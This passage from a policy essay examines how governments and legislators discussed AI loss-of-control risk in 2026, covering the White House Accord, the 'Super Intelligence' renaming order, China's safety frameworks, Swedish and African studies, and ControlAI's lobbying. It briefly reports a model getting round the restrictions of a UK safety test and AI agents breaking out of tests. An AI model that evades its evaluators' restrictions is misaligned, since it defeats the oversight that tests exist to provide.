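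In 2026 these leaders were responding to events, whereas the earlier warnings at Bletchley and Seoul had rested mainly on expert judgement about future systems. A government can more easily drop a speculative warning when its priorities change, as several did in 2025, than ignore a company whose models have attacked someone.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration responded to the same incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

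1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
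4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer, monitoring alignment during training, is surprising from an administration that had spent 18 months steering the conversation away from safety. It means looking for the problem that governments at Bletchley had called "unintended issues of control". Trump's officials have changed their position on this problem more than their language. They still reject the global rules that other governments want, but they now accept that companies might build a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, and that someone outside the company should check.

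The companies committed to less than they had in Seoul in one important respect, because none of the four layers sets out when a company must stop developing a model. A board committee could hear that a model was dangerous, approve a plan to fix it and let training continue. But under the Seoul commitments, each company judged for itself whether it had kept its promises, and an outside auditor could make that harder to misrepresent.

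The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

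The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's task force met the companies and they set dates for four goals. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it a "nonbinding accord". By 31 December, each company has to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies that miss this date face no penalty. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

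The AI companies will hire auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit against. This may be practical, since auditors can help write the standards. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, and can refuse to approve the accounts. If AI companies choose both the auditors and the standards, a company with weak controls could still meet the standards and pass.

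The government could check some of this itself, because the Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models and develops standards. However, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), White House officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might not welcome a test result that delays one of their models.

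### What the new name does

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). This executive order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to rewrite anything they have already published, so the AI Action Plan of 2025 keeps its name.

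The order presents the change as a judgement about what AI can do, claiming that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to speak of artificial intelligence (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages are junk, and people have set it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. Federal agencies have therefore had to call spam filters Super Intelligence since 29 September, although the filters' capabilities did not change.

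The new name also makes official statements harder to interpret. The State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the supply chain for AI, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". This description no longer shows what American diplomats expect AI to become, though a reader in 2025 might have taken it to mean that they were helping to build machines far cleverer than people. Similarly, the Accord on Super Intelligence covers models that companies already train and sell, so officials could sign it without believing that superintelligence in the usual sense was possible.

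Officials who want to warn about superintelligence can no longer use that word without risking confusion, because Trump has ordered that AI be renamed "Super Intelligence". They can use a longer description, but a headline about banning "superintelligence" may now sound to some people like a plan to ban ordinary chatbots. According to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), the rebranding came "amid calls to rein in its development". It makes those calls harder to explain, whether or not Trump intended that. He has not entirely dismissed the danger, saying on 4 December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

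Agencies have adopted the term unevenly. The order sets no date for them to switch, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), and three days after Trump signed it, the White House website still read "Lead the World in AI". The Pax Silica page uses "AI" four times further down. Six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. An official who writes "AI" may be resisting the order or just using an old programme's name.

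The day after Trump signed the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the old term, "artificial intelligence". Trump has since called people who keep using it "the enemy". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that the next Congress would use "SI" only for models that are superintelligent or close to it. An American politician's choice of term may soon reflect party loyalty more than expectations about the technology.

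Earlier name changes were also a poor guide to what governments thought. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the Institute kept studying loss of control and was still warning a year later that it could be catastrophic. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

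The meaning of "Super Intelligence" may change again. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), says that the order leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged but directs Kratsios to propose a new legal definition. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, he had 60 days to do so, until 28 November. Federal law still refers to artificial intelligence until Congress acts. If Congress adopted a narrower definition that covered only the most capable systems, "Super Intelligence" would have a different meaning in later federal reports than in one written in October 2026.

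## How official talk differs between countries

In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversaw the release of an AI safety framework. Its drafters could not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Nine months after the framework's release, in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken told Congress that he doubted anyone in China was discussing the risks of advanced AI.

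If only American and British officials worry about losing control of AI, China would probably never accept limits on it. If Chinese officials worry too, an agreement is possible but far from certain, because they may fear superintelligence and still want to build it first, as some members of Congress do.

### What Chinese officials say at home

When the drafters expanded the framework in September 2025, they added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then begin to gather resources and seek power. This leap resembles the "intelligence explosion" that the Obama White House set aside in 2016. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and want "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Presumably, this means a system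 would stop automatically at some limit or an operator could stop it by hand, though neither method would help much if the system could disable it.

The drafters covered nearly thirty risks. They expect a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor" and want developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data.

The most alarming language came from scholars who explained the framework to Chinese readers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought "existential risks" into policy, and gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that it aimed to protect the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily (2025). The regulator published Wang's commentary on its website, so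 officials were at least content with that reading.

Companies don't have to follow the framework. China's binding AI rules have mostly concerned politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to remain the priority. They add that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an official who promises AI safety may be thinking of censorship or protection against hackers.

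Some binding rules may follow. Standards officials published a plan for putting the first framework into practice within four months. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, but that could mean an agent deleting the wrong files, a much smaller problem than AI competing with people for power.

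China's top leaders have said less. In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so people who run the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. In the state news agency Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping spends most of his speech on basic research, chips, data, industrial uses and how China can "win superiority". In one paragraph he warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asks for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

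Xi also spoke of control in two senses. He wanted Chinese chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning that foreign suppliers could not cut China off, and he wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, points out that Chinese officials may also mean political control or cyber security. Counting the word "control" in Chinese documents would therefore greatly overstate the concern about runaway AI.

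Official summaries can also omit leaders' concerns. Arcesati writes that at a Politburo session in January 2026, Xi warned of loss of control during a discussion of future technologies in general. On risk, the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, contains only an instruction to "guard against related risks". Foreign analysts usually see only these summaries, so a bland one is weak evidence that the leaders said nothing more.

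By the summer Xi was warning about AI more openly. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it was going wrong. But he was still there mainly to encourage the scientists, and in the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026) he says that China is rapidly changing from a participant in world science into a pioneer and leader.

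### What they say to foreigners

Chinese officials' strongest statements of concern in 2025 were in the domestic framework, not in texts for foreign readers. This suggests that they weren't expressing concern abroad that they didn't feel at home, as governments sometimes do.

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at an international conference in Shanghai that July, has 13 points. Most are about infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, proposes risk assessments, testing and emergency planning. The plan repeats the Politburo's phrase about unprecedented risks and calls for "controllability", but does not mention AI escaping control. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, spoke in general terms about balancing development and security, SpaceDaily reported.

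Less than two months later, the regulator released the expanded framework during a domestic cyber security week. China could have presented it at United Nations meetings the following week, but used them to promote the spread of AI through other countries' economies. Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign that the framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. They acknowledge some evidence that it was aimed at foreign audiences, such as the official English translation.

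Xi himself raised the concern with a largely foreign audience in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control that was specific to AI.

She doubts that Xi shares Western researchers' fear of misaligned superintelligence. The day before his speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay about keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI. That concern is closer to passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop overseeing machines, than to machines resisting human control.

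Xi had diplomatic reasons to sound responsible. He announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and celebrated a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. He also asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", probably a complaint about American restrictions on technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks such lines are aimed at countries that have no leading AI companies and fear being left out.

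Other officials think part of the danger comes from American models. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen also had reason to worry about Chinese models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

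### How far Washington and Beijing have agreed

Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses the term "super intelligence" so broadly that the dialogue's subject is hard to infer from its name.

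When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

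None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become, so nobody has yet tested the claim that China would refuse such a limit. In Shenzhen it was President Trump who objected to global rules. But Xi gave up little by calling for cooperation if he expected Trump to turn it down. Letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would be a much bigger concession.

Chinese rules already allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, but a Chinese developer paying a Chinese assessor falls far short of an arrangement that the US government could rely on.

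### Professors and politicians in Sweden

Sweden is a rich, highly digitised country with no leading AI developer. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who led its public debate on AI. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI and found 318. They kept the 74 that did more than mention it in passing.

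An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the articles among themselves and recorded whether risk was part of each article's main argument. If it was, they marked the risk as short-term when the writer described a concrete problem, such as biased facial recognition, and as long-term when the writer described a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence.

| Writers | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
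|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| People in industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Academics and industry together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Politicians wrote 12 articles by these figures, although Bruinsma and colleagues count 14 elsewhere in the paper. On either count, politicians wrote none of the 11 articles about long-term risk. That could be chance, because if those 11 had been picked at random from the 74 articles, none would have been by politicians about one time in ten. There is better evidence that Swedish politicians avoided the subject of risk altogether, since three-quarters of their articles made no argument about it, compared with 37% of everyone else's.

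A few academics wrote most of the warnings about the long term. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles, and no computer scientist wrote any. Short-term risk grew faster as a subject after the release of ChatGPT.

The coders split up the articles, so there is no way to know how often they would have disagreed about the same one. One of them, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. Another coder handled that article, but Johansson still classified other people's warnings. Opinion articles are also an imperfect guide to what politicians tell parliament, and the data end just before the Bletchley summit.

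Swedish politicians may have left the matter to the European Union, where Bruinsma and colleagues think the important decisions were being made. Ursula von der Leyen gave her 2023 speech about the risk of extinction from AI during the period the Swedish data cover. She speaks for the European Commission, which proposes laws for 27 countries, so her speech may matter more than a dozen newspaper articles. But the speech doesn't show how many European officials agreed with her, and members of the German parliament mostly describe AI as an opportunity for work.

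### Development first in Africa

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, study how African governments talk about AI. They begin with a 2026 quote from Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." They read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, as well as 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten governments and the Union made between 2023 and 2026.

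They rated how strongly each strategy presents AI as a way to transform the economy and modernise public services. All 14 got the top rating, "high". A scale on which everyone scores the same can't show which governments care most about development, but it does show that none of them treats it as secondary. They also rated safety, meaning how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are, and here the governments differed:

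| Safety rating | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

A high rating does not mean that a government fears losing control of AI. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased software and cybercrime, from "structural" ones. Structural risks include power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare. African officials who discussed safety nearly always meant proximate risks.

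Iluobe and Selvan may slightly overstate the absence of structural risks. They count "data colonialism" and the power of large technology platforms, both discussed in Kenya's strategy, as proximate concerns, but by their own definitions dependence on foreign technology and concentrated power are structural. They also treat job losses as proximate, although mass unemployment from more capable AI would be a long-run effect. Still, nothing in Kenya's strategy suggests that officials there expect AI to escape human control.

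Safety often gets less attention in leaders' speeches than in their own strategies. Of the ten governments and organisations with ratings for both, four scored lower in speeches, and only South Africa scored higher. Ethiopia was rated medium-high for its strategy but low for its speeches. Speeches are a better guide than strategies to what a prime minister wants people to remember, because a strategy may reflect what officials and advisers thought a respectable document should contain.

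The speech ratings are based on about three statements for each government, and Iluobe and Selvan don't report how often two readers would agree on a rating. They also want African governments to pay more attention to structural risks, so they had some reason to find a gap. But these weaknesses don't easily account for the uniform enthusiasm for development.

### What could explain the differences

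Officials talk about losing control most in countries that have leading AI developers:

| Place | Leading developers? | Who presses for attention to extreme risks | What officials say about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Campaign groups, researchers, some AI company staff | Legislators propose bans and treaties, while the president opposes global regulation |
| Britain | Yes | Campaign groups such as ControlAI, researchers | Legislators propose a ban, and the prime minister wants an international compact |
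| China | Yes | Experts who advise official bodies | Regulators have discussed it since 2024, and Xi since 2026 |
| Sweden, to October 2023 | No | A few prominent professors | Politicians' opinion articles do not make it a main argument |
| Africa | No | Not measured | Strategies and speeches largely leave it out |

A government with developers in its territory can learn more about the most advanced systems, and would be expected to act if one escaped. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains China's case in a similar way. She writes in the DigiChina forum that decision makers treated the safety of Chinese models as a distant problem when the models lagged behind, and began to sound more concerned as the models approached the frontier.

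Lu's account fits Xi's speeches better than it fits the regulator, whose drafters were already writing in 2024 about AI seeking power. A country near the frontier also has more to gain from reassuring foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the new tone is strategic or opportunistic.

Governments can become worried without hosting a leading developer. Most of the 21 countries that called for control of frontier models in September 2026 have none. The call came after AI agents had broken out of tests, which suggests that hosting developers helps explain which governments worried early, and that later events made others worry too.

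Wealth doesn't match Africa's ratings very well, although economic priorities seem a natural explanation because a government short of hospitals and electricity has urgent uses for its few technology experts. Egypt is considerably richer per person than Rwanda or Ethiopia, but its strategy scores lower on safety than either of theirs. Iluobe and Selvan add that large technology firms influence what governments treat as a priority, though they did not measure this in the documents they studied.

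China also puts development first. According to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, the Politburo's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy helps explain why it has not put key resources behind a few hand-picked AGI companies. But Xi still warns about loss of control, so economic priorities may determine how much of a speech covers risk, but not whether it mentions risk at all.

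Political systems might also affect how officials talk about AI. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research in which Swedish voters followed the parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. Sweden still had strong parties when ChatGPT arrived, yet academics led the debate on AI, so the party system alone can't explain the politicians' silence. Sheehan and Singer suggest that in China, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Communist Party's control. That would give Chinese leaders a reason to fear losing control of AI even if they never thought about extinction.

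The effect of organised advocates is the hardest to isolate. ControlAI writes bills and helps with speeches in Britain, but Britain also has Google DeepMind, and the United States has both campaigners and most of the leading companies. Sweden had well-known advocates but no leading developer. Max Tegmark, a Swedish physicist, helped start the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology, was prominent in the national debate. By October 2023, their efforts had not led politicians to write about long-term risk. Professors who write newspaper articles may have less influence than an organisation that visits legislators every week, but the Swedish case isn't enough to establish this. China shows that officials can take up the subject without a public campaign like ControlAI's, as long as experts can reach them another way.

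The evidence can therefore rule out the simplest versions of these explanations, but it can't show how much each factor matters, because there are too few countries and the studies use newspaper articles in one place and government strategies in another. Searching the 33 parliaments' speeches for mentions of loss of control would at least compare the same kind of source in each country. ControlAI's attempts to have legislators introduce bills in more countries could provide a better test. If legislators in a country with no leading AI developer began to discuss superintelligence soon after ControlAI arrived, while legislators in similar countries did not, advocacy would be the most likely reason.

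## What prompts legislators to speak

Legislators often hear from campaigners and AI companies at about the same time as alarming events occur, so it is hard to tell which of these prompts them to talk about advanced AI. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of a message by choosing at random which legislators receive it. Most other evidence consists of campaigners' own records, hearing witness lists and the order of events.

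### Facts and stories

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether a story gets a legislator's attention as well as facts do. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. They wrote six versions of the email, combining three kinds of content with two themes, competition and ethics. The content was a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet or, for the control group, only some background on the think tank. One story, they explained in a later article, was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

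The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information and 34% higher among those that received a story.

These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many engaged in the control group. The table applies the increases to three illustrative control-group rates.

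| Engagement in the control group | With expert information (+28%) | With a story (+34%) | Extra offices per 1,000 emails containing a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 15% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 51 |

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how often legislators respond to email. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reported that state legislators answered 17.3% of messages written by people and 15.4% of those written by an AI model. Answering takes more effort than clicking a link, but those messages appeared to come from constituents, whom legislators have more reason to please than a think tank. So the bottom row of the table is probably generous, and even in that row about four in five offices would have ignored the story.

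Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked just as well as expert information. If the rate in the control group were 5%, the gap between the two would be only three offices per 1,000. They also found that the ethical theme engaged legislators as much as the economic one, regardless of party. Offices responded more in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had done little about AI.

The control group's email linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet, so part of the increase may only reflect that people would rather read about AI than about a think tank. The experiment also measured clicks, which may have been made by an assistant and are weak evidence that a legislator will speak about AI. The stories that Schiff and Schiff describe were about present harms and competition with China, so they don't show how a legislator would react to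 a story about human extinction.

Legislators may also respond more when the story is the sender's own. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it.

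### ControlAI's campaign

A legislator who clicks on a link risks nothing, while one who warns of human extinction in public risks looking foolish. ControlAI, which wrote Sobel's bill, tries to get British parliamentarians to take that risk in stages. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how she and her colleagues at the group do it:

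1. They contact parliamentarians cold. When they began, they knew nobody in Parliament.
2. They hold an introductory briefing, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez gave 140 of these between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.
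3. They ask the parliamentarian to sign a statement. More than 100 had done so by February 2026.
4. They encourage supporters to speak publicly, for example in newspaper articles.
5. They help supporters use Parliament itself, through questions, debates and amendments.

The statement cites scientists and company executives who say reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it calls only for the binding regulation that Labour had already promised. ControlAI raises the case for a ban in later conversations. That may explain why far more parliamentarians signed the statement than the September letter in favour of a ban.

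When García Martínez first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, perhaps because the first few signatures made later ones less embarrassing. She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, the next 30 or 40 came steadily through briefings, and after that supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

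An assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives more detail, but it is not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied the figures for its campaign and had the chance to comment on a draft. Lgonza and the co-author disclose all of this. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work. Among politicians who were not already supporters, 48.5% signed after a meeting.

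At that rate, 160 meetings with new people would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 presumably signed without a meeting. This fits García Martínez's description of support spreading between colleagues. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but the authors think these led to only five to ten signatures.

García Martínez also wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may be true of speeches, but signatures seem to have slowed. ControlAI took about a year to pass 100 in December 2025, or roughly eight a month, and added about 25 in the next five months, or about five a month.

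lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and put it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, against ControlAI's 94. But ControlAI's total includes a lot of peers and members of devolved legislatures. About 46 of its signatories were MPs, which is 35 a year, and Zero Hour's 192 MPs also work out at 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year. It had well-connected leaders and a public that already wanted a referendum, so matching Zero Hour from a standing start is still a good result for ControlAI.

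### How many would have spoken anyway?

A high conversion rate does not show that the briefings changed anyone's mind. Parliamentarians who agree to meet ControlAI are probably more worried about superintelligence than those who don't. Suppose 160 accept and 78 sign. ControlAI's records would look the same whether the briefings persuaded all 78, none of whom had thought about the subject before, or only 18, because the other 60 were already worried and would have signed any sensible statement.

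Other things also changed during the campaign. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was good enough, and that rapid progress made AI feel more immediate. From October 2025, peers could quote the MI5 warning.

ControlAI could find out more by choosing at random which MPs to invite. It would then have to compare how many of the MPs it invited, including those who refused, and how many of those it didn't invite spoke about superintelligence over the following year. Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, has run a similar experiment. He told the Niskanen Center that he had briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills, using random selection to see how the information changed their positions. Legislators also take cues from their best-informed colleagues, according to the same interview. Briefed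 MPs might therefore persuade some of those in ControlAI's comparison group, which would make the campaign look less effective than it was.

Canada is a weaker test. One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza and the co-author say those meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence. Canada has no developer to rival OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the hearings are some evidence that advocates can start a debate in a country without one. But Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal, and Canadian legislators might have invited him to talk about the same dangers without ControlAI.

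ControlAI helps write legislators' speeches and bills, so its influence on what they say is easier to see than its influence on whether they speak. Advocates in the United States also supply text and advice. A bipartisan network of more than 200 state lawmakers meets to discuss AI, and EPIC (2025), a privacy campaign group, briefed the network on bills against algorithmic discrimination. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), some Democratic state legislators have a private group chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", where they adapt each other's bills and share information about industry lobbying. If five of them introduce similar bills, one may have had the idea and the others agreed with it.

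The timing of a bill can also be misleading about what prompted it. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical account of AI safety groups, reports that two of them spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in less than three months. A Republican introduced a bill they supported days after they registered as lobbyists. A bill usually takes longer than that to prepare, so the groups may have approached the legislator earlier, or found one who was already planning to act.

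### Industry witnesses and lobbyists

The public seems to have had little say in the early American debate on AI. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, concluded that experts mostly drove it. Many experts who now testify to Congress work for companies that build or sell AI.

Stanford HAI counted the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were five in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The number jumped to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was 102 in 2025. Industry's share nearly tripled:

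| Witnesses | 2017–18 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Other, including civil society and non-profit groups | 26% | 38% |

In 2025, 37% meant about 38 people. The early percentages would fit as few as three industry witnesses out of 23, so inviting a couple of different people could have changed them a lot. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although "other" is slightly larger and covers organisations with very different views. It sorts the hearings into 12 subjects, none of them specific to extinction or loss of control. The series therefore shows that Congress has become much more interested in AI, but not whether it has become more afraid of it.

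Committees choose their witnesses, and they may invite executives to challenge them as well as to learn from them. More industry witnesses could mean that companies have more influence, or that legislators have more complaints about them.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked at what industry witnesses say and whether senators repeat it. Leach studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Leach classified each witness by employer and field, then grouped statements from across the hearings into themes while taking notes on what the speakers took for granted about AI.

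Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies will build it in line with American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Baroness Berger similarly presented a view attributed to "some experts" as a government forecast.

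The belief that nobody can stop AI matters most when legislators discuss a ban. Blumenthal was worried about the future and thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He knew that some experts wanted a pause, the most direct response, but he ruled it out, saying "I don't think it's going to happen" and comparing the industry to a gold rush.

Leach attributes these shared beliefs largely to the industry, but the evidence for that is weaker. For example, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" two hearings after Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey had used the same image. Booker may have heard it from someone else in the industry, but it is a cliché he could have thought of himself. Leach gives representative examples of each belief without counting how often senators expressed it or disagreed with it.

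The study also overstates how many of the witnesses spoke for the industry. In the text, industry representatives make up ten of 16 participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and places only eight of them solely in the technology industry. Five more have a current or former link to it, including Bengio and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. Both are better known for criticising how companies develop AI than for promoting it. Leach openly takes a critical standpoint, and describes AI as a technology that copies human work and depends on extracting data and natural resources. A researcher who took the dangers of superintelligence seriously might have noticed how often witnesses gave warnings in the same transcripts.

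Industry may encourage legislators to talk about the long-run dangers of AI while discouraging them from proposing strict laws. Altman told the subcommittee that his worst fear was that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but he also asked senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source developers.

Companies also talk to politicians in private, and outsiders can seldom learn what they say. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its AI laboratory alone had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28. Frequent meetings might help explain why ministers sound more relaxed than backbenchers, but a minister whose job is to attract investment would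 probably meet these companies often and sound relaxed even if the meetings had no effect.

In the United States, companies can also make it politically risky to speak out. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million before the 2026 midterm elections, through two political action committees that aimed to unseat politicians they thought did not support AI enough. Axios reported in March that such committees were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. Counts of speeches do not capture legislators who keep quiet for fear of these committees.

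### From April to September 2026

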